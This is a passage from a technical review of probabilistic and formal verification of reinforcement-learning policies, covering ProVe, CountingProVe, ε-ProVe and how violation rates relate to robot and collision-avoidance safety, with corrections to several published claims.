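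Unlike ProVe, SFV gets its ranges by running the network on a sample of points from each box and taking the lowest and highest values it finds. In one test, the real range of an output over the whole input region was about 0.0091 wide, estimated from ten million points. Neurify's range was 11 wide, more than a thousand times too wide, while SFV's was 0.0063 wide, using 20 points.

A range that is too wide only leaves a box undecided, but one that is too narrow can lead to a false verdict. In the example above, the property fails on the last fifth of the piece from 0.5 to 0.75. If SFV draws 20 random points from this piece, all of them will be below 0.7 with probability $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%, and SFV will count the whole piece as safe. Such an error has little effect on an estimate of the safe rate. On three ACAS Xu properties, SFV's safe rates were within 1% of Neurify's, with reported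 speedups of 400% to 726%. But the result is not a proof, however many points SFV samples, and for ProVe the same researchers replaced the sampling with interval arithmetic.

### Cuts by matrix multiplication

ProVe may have to cut millions of boxes, so Corsi and colleagues turned the cutting itself into a matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very quickly. Each box is one row of a matrix, with a lower and an upper bound for every input. With a single input, a row is just $(a, b)$, and leaving $\varepsilon$ out for now, the cut is

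$$
\begin{pmatrix} a & b \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\[2pt] 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix} a & \tfrac{a+b}{2} & \tfrac{a+b}{2} & b \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The result contains both halves side by side, $[a, \frac{a+b}{2}]$ and $[\frac{a+b}{2}, b]$. ProVe then reads the row as two rows of two numbers, which takes no arithmetic. With more inputs, the second matrix has extra columns that copy the other bounds unchanged into both halves. A robot with 12 inputs has 24 numbers per row, so the second matrix is 24 by 48. One multiplication cuts every box in the list along the same input.

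The next step, computing the score ranges, takes most of the time. The ranges on one box don't depend on those of any other, so the graphics processor can work on many boxes at once. If the boxes don't all fit into its memory, ProVe loads them in batches.

### How the cost grows

Parallel hardware only postpones the main problem, which is that the number of boxes can double in every round. Going from a width of 1 down to a width of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ cuts per input. If no box is decided earlier, a network with $n$ inputs ends up with about

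$$
\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{n}
$$

boxes. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is ten thousand boxes with two inputs, ten billion with five and $10^{24}$ with 12. Corsi and colleagues call the cost exponential in $\varepsilon$. For a fixed network it grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, and the exponential growth comes from the number of inputs.

The actual number is usually much lower, because ProVe removes large boxes early. The remaining boxes lie mostly along the boundary where two scores are equal. With one input, this boundary is a few isolated points, as in the table above. With two inputs, it is typically a curve, and halving the boxes' sides doubles the number needed to cover it. With $n$ inputs, halving the sides multiplies the number by about $2^{n-1}$, which is 16 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 2,048 for 12 inputs.

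Corsi's doctoral thesis, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), gives a far more pessimistic formula for the running time. Its exponent grows with the square of the number of rounds, as if the work of successive rounds were multiplied together. The work should be added instead, and since $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots$ comes to about twice its last term, the total is about twice the work of the final round.

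The thesis also compares three ways to choose which input to cut: at random, the input with the widest range, or the input with the largest weights in the network's first layer. It tests them on a simplified version of CartPole, a standard exercise in which a policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. The property to verify was that the cart must move right if the pole is falling to the right. Cutting the widest range worked best. It settled a substantial part of the region in round 13, about six rounds sooner than the other two methods, and after 21 rounds it needed over 90% less memory than the worst case. The size of the benefit depends on the task, though, and in the 2020 experiments with SFV, cutting the widest range first was not significantly better than choosing at random.

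### The gap between the halves

Without a minimum step size, ProVe might never finish, because a box that contains a tie between two scores stays undecided however small it becomes. Corsi and colleagues therefore build $\varepsilon$ into the cutting matrix. In the ProVe paper, the matrix for one input is

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\[2pt] 0 & \tfrac12 - \varepsilon & \tfrac12 + \varepsilon & 1 \end{pmatrix},
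$$

which produces the halves

$$
\Big[a,\; \tfrac{a+b}{2} - \varepsilon b\Big] \quad\text{and}\quad \Big[\tfrac{a+b}{2} + \varepsilon b,\; b\Big].
$$

When $b$ is positive, these halves leave a gap of width $2\varepsilon b$ between them, and ProVe never checks this gap.

A small network shows what can go wrong. Let one action's score be

$$
\mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.01 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x)\big),
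$$

which is a tiny tent of height 0.01 at $x = 0.5$ and 0 for every $x$ at least 0.01 away. The other action always scores 0.005, and the property is that the first score stays lower for $x$ between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the first cut gives $[0, 0.49]$ and $[0.51, 1]$. Interval arithmetic shows that the first score is exactly 0 on both, so the algorithm would prove both halves and return a violation rate of 0%. But at $x = 0.5$ the score is 0.01, and the property fails on 1% of the region.

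The gaps also accumulate with each round of cutting. If every piece needs cutting again, this matrix skips 2% of the range after one round, 5% after two and 10% after three.

The thesis's proof that ProVe always terminates describes a different and better rule for splitting boxes. It assumes that the inputs lie on a grid with spacing $\varepsilon$. If the midpoint of a box is on the grid, both halves include it. If not, one half ends at the grid value just below the midpoint and the other starts at the grid value just above. Splitting ends because the boxes eventually shrink to single grid points, where interval arithmetic gives the exact scores. The worked example in the thesis doesn't follow this rule. It cuts $[0, 0.1]$ into $[0, 0.1]$ and $[0.1, 0.1]$, which would go on forever, whereas the rule gives the single points 0 and 0.1.

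This rule would catch the violation at $x = 0.5$, but not one that lies entirely between two neighbouring grid values. Corsi proves only that the halves together contain every value "up to precision ϵ". He calls ProVe sound, but it is sound only up to that precision. A "no violation" verdict covers the grid inputs and any boxes ProVe proved before they shrank to points.

For a robot, this may be enough. In their navigation experiments, Corsi and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to the precision of the laser sensor, and the network will never receive a reading that the sensor cannot produce. This argument requires the sensor's readings to fall on the same grid after rescaling. It also doesn't automatically apply to inputs the laser does not measure, such as the direction of the target. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) also treat inputs as discrete, because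 a computer can represent only so many digits. This grid is much finer than the precision of a sensor.

Reluplex leaves no such gaps, because the two branches of a ReLU split share the border $b = 0$. Wang and colleagues also describe splitting an input range into halves that share the midpoint. ProVe could avoid the gaps by leaving $\varepsilon$ out of the matrix, stopping at boxes of width $\varepsilon$, and reporting whatever remains as undecided. This would give valid upper and lower bounds on the violation rate, apart from rounding.

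Neurify rounds its bounds outwards to guard against rounding errors, but the published ProVe algorithm does not include this step. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (2026) proposes a solver called JET that, like ProVe, combines interval arithmetic and search on a GPU, but uses safe rounding throughout. The paper's preliminary experiments revealed rounding-related errors in several leading verifiers.

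### ProVe against Neurify

Corsi and colleagues timed ProVe and Neurify on 15 ACAS Xu properties, the ten from the Reluplex paper and five more from the paper on ReluVal, Neurify's predecessor. They used a desktop computer with an eight-core processor, 16 GB of memory and an NVIDIA 2070 graphics card. Wang and colleagues had earlier timed Neurify on the same properties, on a server with eight processor cores and 256 GB of memory. All times are in seconds:

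| Property | Neurify, Wang and colleagues | Neurify, Corsi and colleagues | ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 458.8 | 1,037.4 | 345.1 |
| 2 | 16,491.8 | 19,352.1 | 339.7 |
| 3 | 600.6 | 1,359.9 | 159.2 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 113.6 | 132.3 |
| 5 | 21.4 | 22.1 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 563.6 | 1,278.7 | 64.8 |
| 8 | 33.2 | 412.3 | 11.2 |
| 9 | 921.1 | 643.8 | 43.0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 60.0 | 10.1 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
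| 12 | 0.1 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| 13 | 38.1 | 34.8 | 10.3 |
| 14 | 22.9 | 23.7 | 8.1 |
| 15 | 91.7 | 1,136.6 | 8.2 |
| Total | 19,301 | 25,527 | 1,163 |

ProVe's total time is about 22 times lower than Neurify's on the same desktop. ProVe was slower on properties 4, 6 and 11, and negligibly slower on property 12. Corsi and colleagues attribute this to the time ProVe needs to load its data into the graphics card's memory, which exceeds the verification time when a property is easy.

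Two of the Neurify figures in the ProVe paper are doubtful. The paper gives a speedup of 16.61 for property 15, but the printed times imply 138. Neurify's times for the 15 properties also don't add up to the printed total. Both discrepancies disappear if Neurify took 136.55 seconds on property 15 and the total counts property 1 twice. The correct total would then be 24,489 seconds, and the overall speedup 21.

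Property 2 has a much larger effect, since it accounts for about three quarters of Neurify's total time. Without it, and with the corrected time for property 15, ProVe was about six times as fast. Neurify's times also differ widely between the two papers, by a factor of more than 50 on properties 10 and 12, which the difference in hardware alone is unlikely to explain. Compared with the times Wang and colleagues published, ProVe was slower on five properties instead of four.

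The comparison shows that many quick interval calculations on a graphics card can compete with fewer, tighter ones on an ordinary processor, at least for networks with five inputs. It doesn't show that the two tools gave equally strong answers, because the table in the ProVe paper lists times but not verdicts or the value of $\varepsilon$. A tool that may skip everything between grid points also has less to check than one that must cover the whole region.

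## Does a low violation rate mean a safe agent?

A low violation rate means that a policy breaks a rule on only a small share of the rule's input region. The agent's safety also depends on how often it meets those inputs and whether the rule captures the real danger. Corsi and colleagues argue that the rate is still a good guide to safety. They tested it on collision avoidance and on two robots.

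### Violation rates and collisions

The collision avoidance experiment used HorizontalCAS, a version of the ACAS Xu task that comes with a large dataset of dangerous encounters. It compared six models, chosen from many trained ones, that had all reached the maximum reward but had very different violation rates. The rates measure violations of two rules: never turn left when an intruder is close on the left, and never turn right when one is close on the right.

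| Model | Violation rate | Estimated collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 50% | 14.21% |
| 2 | about 40% | 9.34% |
| 3 | about 30% | 8.22% |
| 4 | about 20% | 5.04% |
| 5 | about 10% | 3.71% |
| 6 | about 5% | 0.72% |
| Meets all 15 standard properties | – | 0.56% |

The violation and collision rates fall together, and the reward alone would not have distinguished the first six models. But Corsi and colleagues estimated the collision rates by comparing each model's advice with the correct action in the dataset, not from real or simulated flights. A model that turns towards nearby intruders will often disagree with the correct action, so some of the correlation probably comes from measuring similar mistakes twice. The table also has only one model at each violation rate, so it can't show how much collision rates vary among models with the same violation rate.

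### Equal success, unequal safety

The first robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot3, drives without a map towards a target at constant speed. Its network has 12 inputs: the direction of the target and 11 laser distances spread over the half-circle in front of the robot. The three outputs are scores for turning left, going straight and turning right. One rule requires the robot to go straight if the target is ahead and the laser detects no obstacle. The other two forbid turning left or right towards a close obstacle.

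The second robot is a Panda arm that has to reach a target point in space. Its nine inputs are six joint angles and the target's three coordinates, and each of its 12 actions turns one joint a small step in one direction. Each joint has two rules, one for each end of its range, that forbid turning it further in that direction once it has reached the limit, whatever the other inputs are.

Corsi and colleagues tracked the success rate and the safe rate over repeated training runs. Early policies were surprisingly safe because the agent had not yet learned the task and tended to stay still or move around the same spot. Safety then improved along with success. Later it became unstable, and policies with the same success rate differed widely in safety. Towards the end of training, safety fell overall. Corsi and colleagues think the agents began taking shorter, riskier paths to earn more reward.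 The last policy from a training run may therefore not be the best one to deploy.

Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2021), in *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation*, found similar differences with a simulated boat on moving water. Two of their three rules forbid turning towards a nearby obstacle on one side, and the third requires a roughly straight course when there are obstacles on both sides. They checked the most successful policies from several runs of a training method that reached over 95% of its targets. The average violation rates for the three rules were 9.3%, 3.0% and 7.1% in one run, and 0%, 0% and 3.4% in another.

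### Is the rate an upper bound on the probability of failure?

The violation rate is not always an upper bound on an agent's probability of failure, because it weights every input in the region equally, while an agent meets some inputs far more often than others. Corsi and colleagues nevertheless call it "an upper bound for the actual probability of failure". Corsi repeats this in his thesis, and the aquatic study makes the same claim.

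Let $V$ be the part of the region $X$ where the policy breaks the rule, and $p(x)$ the probability density of the inputs that the agent meets while it is in $X$. The probability that the agent breaks the rule at such a moment is

$$
P = \int_V p(x)\,dx.
$$

If all inputs in $X$ are equally likely, the violation rate $v$ equals $P$, the probability that an input the agent encounters is a violation. If violations fill 1% of $X$ but make up 30% of the inputs the agent encounters, $v$ is 1% and $P$ is 30%. If no input is more than $M$ times as likely as under a uniform distribution, then $P \le Mv$, but ProVe can't supply $M$ because it analyses only the network.

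A policy's inputs are normally unevenly distributed, because its own actions determine which inputs come next. For example, a robot that has learned to drive close to walls spends much of its time beside an obstacle. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) therefore distinguishes the size of an unsafe region from its probability mass.

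Corsi and colleagues support their claim with two plots for CartPole, the pole-balancing exercise. One shows the states that the agent visited most often in 10,000 episodes, and the other shows the states where ProVe found violations. The violations lie in states that the agent rarely reached, so here $P$ is well below $v$. The plots are a good argument for verification, because ordinary testing would probably have missed these violations. But they cover only one task, and another policy could have its violations in the states it visits most.

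A more direct way to estimate $P$ is to run the agent and count how often its inputs fall into the boxes that ProVe has marked as violated. The estimate would hold only for conditions like those in the test. $P$ also differs from the probability of an accident, because a robot can turn towards an obstacle and still stop in time, or hit something without breaking any of the chosen rules.

### Inputs that cannot occur

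A property's region is usually a box with a separate range for each input, so it includes combinations that the world may never produce. One navigation rule in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, by Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), forbids driving forward when an obstacle is close in front. The box limits the laser reading straight ahead to between 0 and 0.05, but the other ten readings and the target's position can take any value. It therefore includes scenes where the readings alternate between near and far from one laser beam to the next.

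A policy that has not encountered impossible sensor readings may handle them badly, which raises the violation rate without making the robot more dangerous. Impossible inputs can also make the violation rate misleadingly low. Suppose only a tenth of the inputs in the region can occur, and the policy breaks the rule on half of those and on no others. The violation rate is then 5% over the whole region but 50% over the inputs that can occur.

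Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect for policies with memory. Such a network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next, and many combinations of these numbers can never arise. The researchers trained ten policies to avoid obstacles on each of three grids. They then computed violation rates first over all hidden states and then only over those that a classifier judged possible:

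| Grid | All hidden states | Possible hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% |
| 8 × 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% |
| 16 × 16 | 4.94% | 0.79% |

These are estimates from random samples, but for the smallest grid a much slower exact calculation gave almost the same result, 1.44%. Including impossible states multiplied the rate by about 17 on that grid but by only 1.6 on the next, so no fixed correction would work. The rates that exclude impossible states still treat all possible hidden states as equally likely.

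The same problem may affect the aquatic results, because the boat's networks also contained a memory layer and the three rules restrict only the current sensor readings and the target.

### Who chooses the properties?

ProVe can only measure violations of rules that someone has written down. Corsi and colleagues prefer a few broad rules, such as "never turn towards a close obstacle", to many narrow ones, because narrow rules require detailed knowledge of the task and enforcing them strictly can reduce the agent's performance. In the collision avoidance experiment, the best model under two broad rules had an estimated collision rate of 0.72%, almost the same as the 0.56% for the model that met all 15 standard properties. The 0.56% rate also shows that meeting all 15 properties does not rule out collisions. The comparison is rough because it rests on two models and several of the standard properties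 were written for one particular ACAS Xu network.

Broad rules cover so many situations that few policies obey them everywhere, so a yes-or-no check would nearly always find a violation. This is the main reason for measuring a rate instead. Corsi adds in his thesis that a rate of zero isn't the goal, since a dangerous decision can sometimes lead to a better result in the long run. A rate of 3% could therefore consist of sensible exceptions or of serious faults, and someone has to examine the violating inputs to find out which.

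The violation rate also depends on the limits of the region. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues set the limit for the distance to the obstacle ahead at 0.05 because they had measured that the robot needs at least this distance to turn away at full speed. If they had used 0.5 and the wider region contained no further violations, the rate would have been ten times lower for the same policy. Violation rates can therefore be compared only between policies tested on the same region.

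Hand-written rules do not cover every danger. During training, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues counted how many of their rules applied whenever the robot reached an unsafe state. The average was below one, so in some of these states no rule applied. After each unsafe step, they therefore added a rule that forbids the same action in a small box around the state where it happened. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) develops this idea by collecting and refining rules throughout training.

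A low average violation rate can hide frequent violations of the rule that is most dangerous to break. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021), Pore, Corsi and colleagues trained a simulated surgical robot to lift fat tissue off a kidney and expose a tumour. Eleven rules required its instrument to stay inside a safe workspace. Adding a penalty for leaving the workspace or touching an organ reduced the average violation rate from 27.02% to 3.07%, and the robot exposed the tumour almost equally well. But even with the penalty, only nine of the rules had a violation rate of 0%. The other two had rates of 9.4% and 24.4%, and the 24.4% rate was for the limit that protects the spine. Pore and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rules whose violation would do the most harm.

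They also trained policies with penalties for only some of the limits. One of these policies never broke the three rules it was trained on, but broke another on 100% of its region. A policy taken halfway through training with all the penalties had an average violation rate of 39.31%, worse than the policy trained without any. The high safety that Corsi and colleagues saw early in training is therefore not a general pattern.

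### Violation rates in training

If the rate is a useful measure of safety, an obvious next step is to train agents to lower it. ProVe is too slow to run at every training step, so Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues estimate the rate by sampling. When the agent enters the region of a rule, they draw $m$ random inputs from that region and count the number $k$ on which the policy would break the rule. The agent then receives

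$$
r - \frac{k}{m}
$$

instead of its ordinary reward $r$. Unlike a penalty for collisions, this one can discourage a dangerous decision before the robot has hit anything.

On ten partly trained policies, ProVe computed an average violation rate of 76.53% and took about two and a half minutes. Sampling 100 inputs gave 76.00% in about 0.05 seconds. The sampled estimate is accurate enough for a penalty, but like SFV, sampling gives no guarantee.

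The researchers compared four versions of PPO, a standard training algorithm, in a simulated environment that the robot had not seen before. These are averages for the best policies from each run:

| Training | Goals reached | Collision cost | Sampled violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 | 63.7 |
| Penalty for each collision | 6.4 | 25.5 | 29.2 |
| Penalty for the violation rate | 7.7 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
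| Limit on total collision cost | 2.5 | 18.2 | 19.5 |

The violation penalty gave the lowest collision cost and, among the three safer methods, the most goals. The collision cost is more convincing than the violation rate, since an agent trained to reduce its violations should score well on violations. The last row shows that an agent can have a low violation rate and achieve little.

ProVe's own measurements were less clear. In a training environment with fixed obstacles, the violation rates for the three rules totaled 1.24 without a penalty, 1.21 with a collision penalty and 1.11 with the violation penalty. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, even though the agent without a penalty had a higher collision cost. With moving obstacles, the totals were 1.0, 0.44 and 0.31. The violation rate therefore tracked collisions much better with moving obstacles than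 with fixed ones.

Later work uses the location of violations as well as their size. In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024) record a small box around each state that led to a violation and merge similar boxes. Some training episodes then start inside these boxes, so the agent gets more practice where it has failed. The share of such episodes declines over time.

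They used a formal tool to measure violation rates in three of these boxes for navigation policies from four training algorithms. The extra practice lowered the average rate in ten of the 12 comparisons. In the third box, the rate fell from 0.59% to 0.22% for PPO but rose from 0.8% to 1% for TRPO, a related algorithm. All three boxes came from training runs that used the new method, so the test somewhat favours it. Marzari and colleagues also describe the rates as probabilities of colliding, which again assumes that all inputs in a box are equally likely.

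Knowing where violations occur can also help train other networks. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) does this for networks that serve as safety certificates for a system. Its method approximates the regions where a certificate's conditions fail, draws counterexamples from them, and uses these for further training. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) uses a map of the policy's unsafe regions to build a run-time guard, without changing the policy.

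## Can the unsafe share of the inputs be counted exactly?

The unsafe share of the inputs can in principle be counted exactly, but exact counting has so far worked only for very small networks. Most methods therefore estimate this share or list regions that are probably safe, and their guarantees vary widely in strength.

### The counting problem

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari and colleagues extend ordinary verification to counting. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of inputs in the region $X$ that break the property. An ordinary verifier decides whether $\Gamma$ is empty. The counting problem is to find the size of $\Gamma$, and the violation rate is $|\Gamma| / |X|$. They place the inputs on a fine grid, so $|\Gamma|$ is a number of points rather than the volume it would be without a grid.

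Any sound and complete verifier can count the unsafe inputs by checking whether any input in a given box breaks the property and whether any satisfies it. If none breaks it, the whole box is safe, and if none satisfies it, the whole box is unsafe. Otherwise, the method cuts the box in half and checks each half. In a small example with two inputs and a grid spacing of 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 grid points break the property, so the violation rate is 87.7%.

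Counting the unsafe share exactly takes a very large number of queries. It took between 196 and 234 minutes for each of three networks with two inputs and 64 ReLUs. For networks with five inputs, it had produced no answer after 24 hours.

### Why counting is harder than finding one violation

A single counterexample proves that a violation exists, but no similarly short evidence proves an exact count. A list of a thousand violations proves only that there are at least a thousand.

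Such counting problems form the class #P ("sharp P"). It contains the counting version of every problem in NP, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class. Counting can be hard even when finding one solution is easy. For example, fast algorithms can find a way to give every worker a different job they are qualified for, if one exists, but counting all the ways to do so is #P-complete.

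Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-complete by reusing the 3-SAT network from the NP-completeness proof. In that network, a violation is an input that makes every clause true. If each input must be 0 or 1, every satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violation. For example, the formula $X_1 \vee X_2 \vee X_3$ is true for seven of its eight assignments, so its network has seven violations. A fast way to count violations would therefore be a fast way to count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula, a standard #P-complete problem.

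Without the restriction to 0 and 1, this network also accepts inputs such as $1/2$. But exact volumes are just as hard to compute. To see why, pass each input through a steep ramp made of two ReLUs:

$$
r(x) = \frac{1}{2\delta}\Big[\max\big(0,\, x - \tfrac12 + \delta\big) - \max\big(0,\, x - \tfrac12 - \delta\big)\Big].
$$

The ramp is 0 for $x$ below $\tfrac12 - \delta$ and 1 for $x$ above $\tfrac12 + \delta$. With $n$ inputs between 0 and 1, the region then consists of $2^n$ equal cubes, one per assignment, separated by thin strips. Each cube contains either only violations or none. If $\delta$ is small enough, multiplying the violation rate by $2^n$ and rounding gives the number of satisfying assignments.

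The difficulty of estimating the rate depends on what kind of error is acceptable. A method whose estimate is always within a factor of two of the true rate could distinguish no violations from one, so it could solve 3-SAT. Estimating the rate to within a fixed number of percentage points is easy. For $n$ random inputs, the probability that the measured rate is off by more than $t$ is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$ (Hoeffding's inequality), regardless of the network or how many inputs it has. A million samples give the rate to within 0.17 percentage points with 99% confidence. However, sampling can easily miss very rare violations, and it doesn't divide the region into safe and unsafe parts.

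### CountingProVe

The same paper presents a randomised method, CountingProVe, which narrows the region until exact counting is feasible and then scales the result back up:

1. Sample inputs from the current box and find those that break the property.
2. Cut the box along one input at the median of these violations, so that each side contains about half of them.
3. Keep one side at random and discard the other.
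4. Repeat until an exact counter can finish the remaining box within a fraction of a second.

Suppose that after $s$ cuts the remaining box fills a share $A$ of the original region and has a violation rate of $v$. The estimate for the whole region is

$$
2^{\,s-\beta}\, A\, v.
$$

The factor $2^s$ compensates for the discarded sides, and $\beta$ is a safety margin that lowers the estimate slightly.

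In the earlier example, the property fails for every $x$ above 0.7, so the true rate is 30% and the median violation is 0.85. If CountingProVe keeps the left side, 0 to 0.85, the estimate without the safety margin is $2 \times 0.85 \times (0.15/0.85) = 30\%$. If it keeps the right side, where every input is a violation, the estimate is $2 \times 0.15 \times 1 = 30\%$. A badly placed cut at 0.5 would give 0% on the left and 60% on the right, but the average would still be 30%.

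The average is correct wherever the cuts fall. CountingProVe reaches any particular final box with probability $1/2^s$, which the factor $2^s$ cancels. With the safety margin, the average is $2^{-\beta}$ times the true rate. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, then implies that a single estimate is too high with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$. CountingProVe makes $t$ estimates and keeps the lowest, which is too high only if all of them are. The result is therefore a valid lower bound on the violation rate with probability at least

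$$
1 - 2^{-\beta t}.
$$

The experiments used $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$, which gives 99.2% confidence in the lower bound. Applying the same procedure to the safe inputs gives an upper bound. Both bounds hold together with probability at least 98.4%, slightly less than the 99% reported in the paper. The guarantee also assumes an exact count in the final box, but the experiments used ProVe, which can skip thin slices between its boxes.

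| Network | Exact violation rate | Time (minutes) | CountingProVe's interval | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, first network | 20.78% | 234 | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 |
| 2 inputs, second network | 55.22% | 196 | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 |
| 2 inputs, third network | 68.05% | 210 | 66.21% to 69.1% | 45 |
| 5 inputs | none after 24 hours | – | 48.59% to 52.22% | 124 |
| 10 inputs | none after 24 hours | – | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 |
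| ACAS Xu, property 2 | none after 24 hours | – | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 |

Across all the ACAS Xu networks tested on property 2, CountingProVe's intervals for the unsafe share were 2.83 percentage points wide on average and took about four hours each to compute. On five networks that satisfy property 3, the lower bound was correctly 0%, but the upper bounds were between 2.3% and 2.9%, so CountingProVe can't replace a proof that no violation exists.

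Plain sampling does better than CountingProVe on these benchmarks. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023), the same group drew a million random inputs for each of 33 of the networks, which took about half a second per network. The violation rates for property 2 were at most 2.8%, and all of them fell inside CountingProVe's intervals. By Hoeffding's inequality, a million samples give a 99% interval 0.33 percentage points wide. CountingProVe has no clear advantage for rare violations either, because a single run that ends in a box without violations reduces the lower bound to 0%.

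### ε-ProVe and tolerance limits

The 2023 paper by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, published at the AAAI conference in 2024, is mainly about ε-ProVe, a method that returns a list of boxes on which the property appears to hold. An exact list of the safe regions would also give an exact count, so producing that list is at least as hard as counting.

ε-ProVe cuts the region into boxes as ProVe does, but it tests each box on $n$ random inputs. It marks the box as safe if none of them breaks the property and as unsafe if all of them do. Otherwise it cuts the box again, up to a set limit. ProVe's forerunner SFV also took its ranges from samples, but ε-ProVe has a rule for how many samples are enough. The rule comes from work that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942 on tolerance limits, which are bounds that hold for at least a stated share of a population.

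Suppose violations fill more than a share $1 - R$ of a box. Each random input then misses them with probability below $R$, and all $n$ inputs miss them with probability below $R^n$. If every sample is safe, one can therefore conclude that at least a share $R$ of the box is safe, with confidence

$$
\alpha = 1 - R^n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln R}.
$$

For $R = 99.5\%$ and $\alpha = 99.9\%$, this gives $\ln 0.001 / \ln 0.995$, or 1,379 samples after rounding up, regardless of the network's size.

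Each box tested adds a chance of error, so for the conclusion to hold for $m$ boxes at once, $\alpha^{1/m}$ replaces $\alpha$ in the formula for $n$. Ten thousand boxes require 3,216 samples each, and the experiments used 3,500. The paper sets $m$ according to the number of boxes in the final lists, but it should count every box tested, since ε-ProVe could have wrongly accepted any of them. The correction is small because $n$ grows slowly with $m$, and 3,500 samples are enough for about 41,000 tests.

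### What ε-ProVe guarantees

With these settings, there is at least a 99.9% probability that every box marked as safe is at least 99.5% safe by volume. Up to 0.5% of each box may still break the property, and the guarantee doesn't limit where these violations lie or how serious they are. If violations fill 0.01% of a box, 3,500 random samples will miss all of them about 70% of the time.

One ACAS Xu network breaks property 2 on about 0.15% of the input region. ε-ProVe could mark that whole region as safe without breaking its guarantee, whereas a correct UNSAT verdict means there are no violations. In an experiment on a network with two inputs, the researchers used ProVe to check 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had marked as safe and found violations in two. The violations filled about 0.03% and 0.05% of their boxes, well within the permitted 0.5%.

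The theorem also guarantees that the list covers at least $\big(\tfrac{k-2}{k}\big)^d$ of the safe inputs, where $d$ is the number of inputs. This assumes the safe set divides exactly into boxes with sides of at least $k\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest side ε-ProVe allows. The safe sets of ReLU networks usually have sloping edges, so no such division exists. The theorem also requires $\varepsilon^d > 1 - R$. With $R = 99.5\%$ and five inputs between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon$ must be above 0.34. The guarantee is only useful if $k$ is at least 3, so the boxes would have to be wider than the input region.

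The better evidence that ε-ProVe finds most of the safe inputs comes from experiments:

| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Safe share found | Time (seconds) | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network 1 | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 0.4 | 79.1% (exact) |
| Small test network 2 | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 0.3 | 44.46% (exact) |
| Robot navigation 1 | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 60.6 | 67.59% (sampled) |
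| Robot navigation 2 | 22 | 1 | 100% | 0.4 | 100% (sampled) |
| Robot navigation 3 | 22 | 845 | 52.95% | 75.5 | 55.93% (sampled) |
| ACAS Xu, property 2, network 2.1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 26.9 | 99.25% (sampled) |
| ACAS Xu, property 2, network 3.3 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 0.4 | 100% (sampled) |

The formal verifier VeriNet confirmed the two 100% results in the table. Across all the networks tested, the safe share ε-ProVe found was on average 1.27% below the reference value. This gap is small compared with the safe share, but it can be large compared with the violation rate. For ACAS Xu network 2.1, the boxes leave out 2.53% of the region, while the sampled violation rate is 0.75%.

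### Sampled ranges inside a verifier

Sampling can also speed up ordinary verification. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) estimate the range of each hidden node from random inputs and pass these ranges to a verifier such as α,β-CROWN. The sampled ranges are narrower than the guaranteed ones, so fewer ReLUs stay undecided. But a range that is too narrow can cause a false UNSAT verdict, just as a rounding error can.

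The researchers acknowledge that Wilks's formula alone gives a weak guarantee here, because it allows some inputs to fall outside a range and doesn't limit how far outside. They therefore widen each range by a margin from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large and small values. If $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the smallest and second-smallest values in the sample, the margin below $Y_1$ is

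$$
\frac{Y_2 - Y_1}{(1-p)^{-a} - 1},
$$

where $p$ is the accepted probability of error and $a$ describes how quickly values become rarer near the minimum. For a network with $m$ hidden nodes, all the ranges are correct with probability at least $1 - 2mp$, provided that the values near each end follow a particular kind of distribution.

That condition is a serious limitation because a narrow spike between the samples doesn't affect $Y_1$, $Y_2$ or $a$, so the margin can't account for it. The theory also assumes smooth functions, but ReLU networks aren't smooth, and the suggested remedy of splitting every ReLU is impractical for large networks. In the paper's toy example, applying the method directly to the output gave a maximum of 18.83, just below the true maximum of 18.89.

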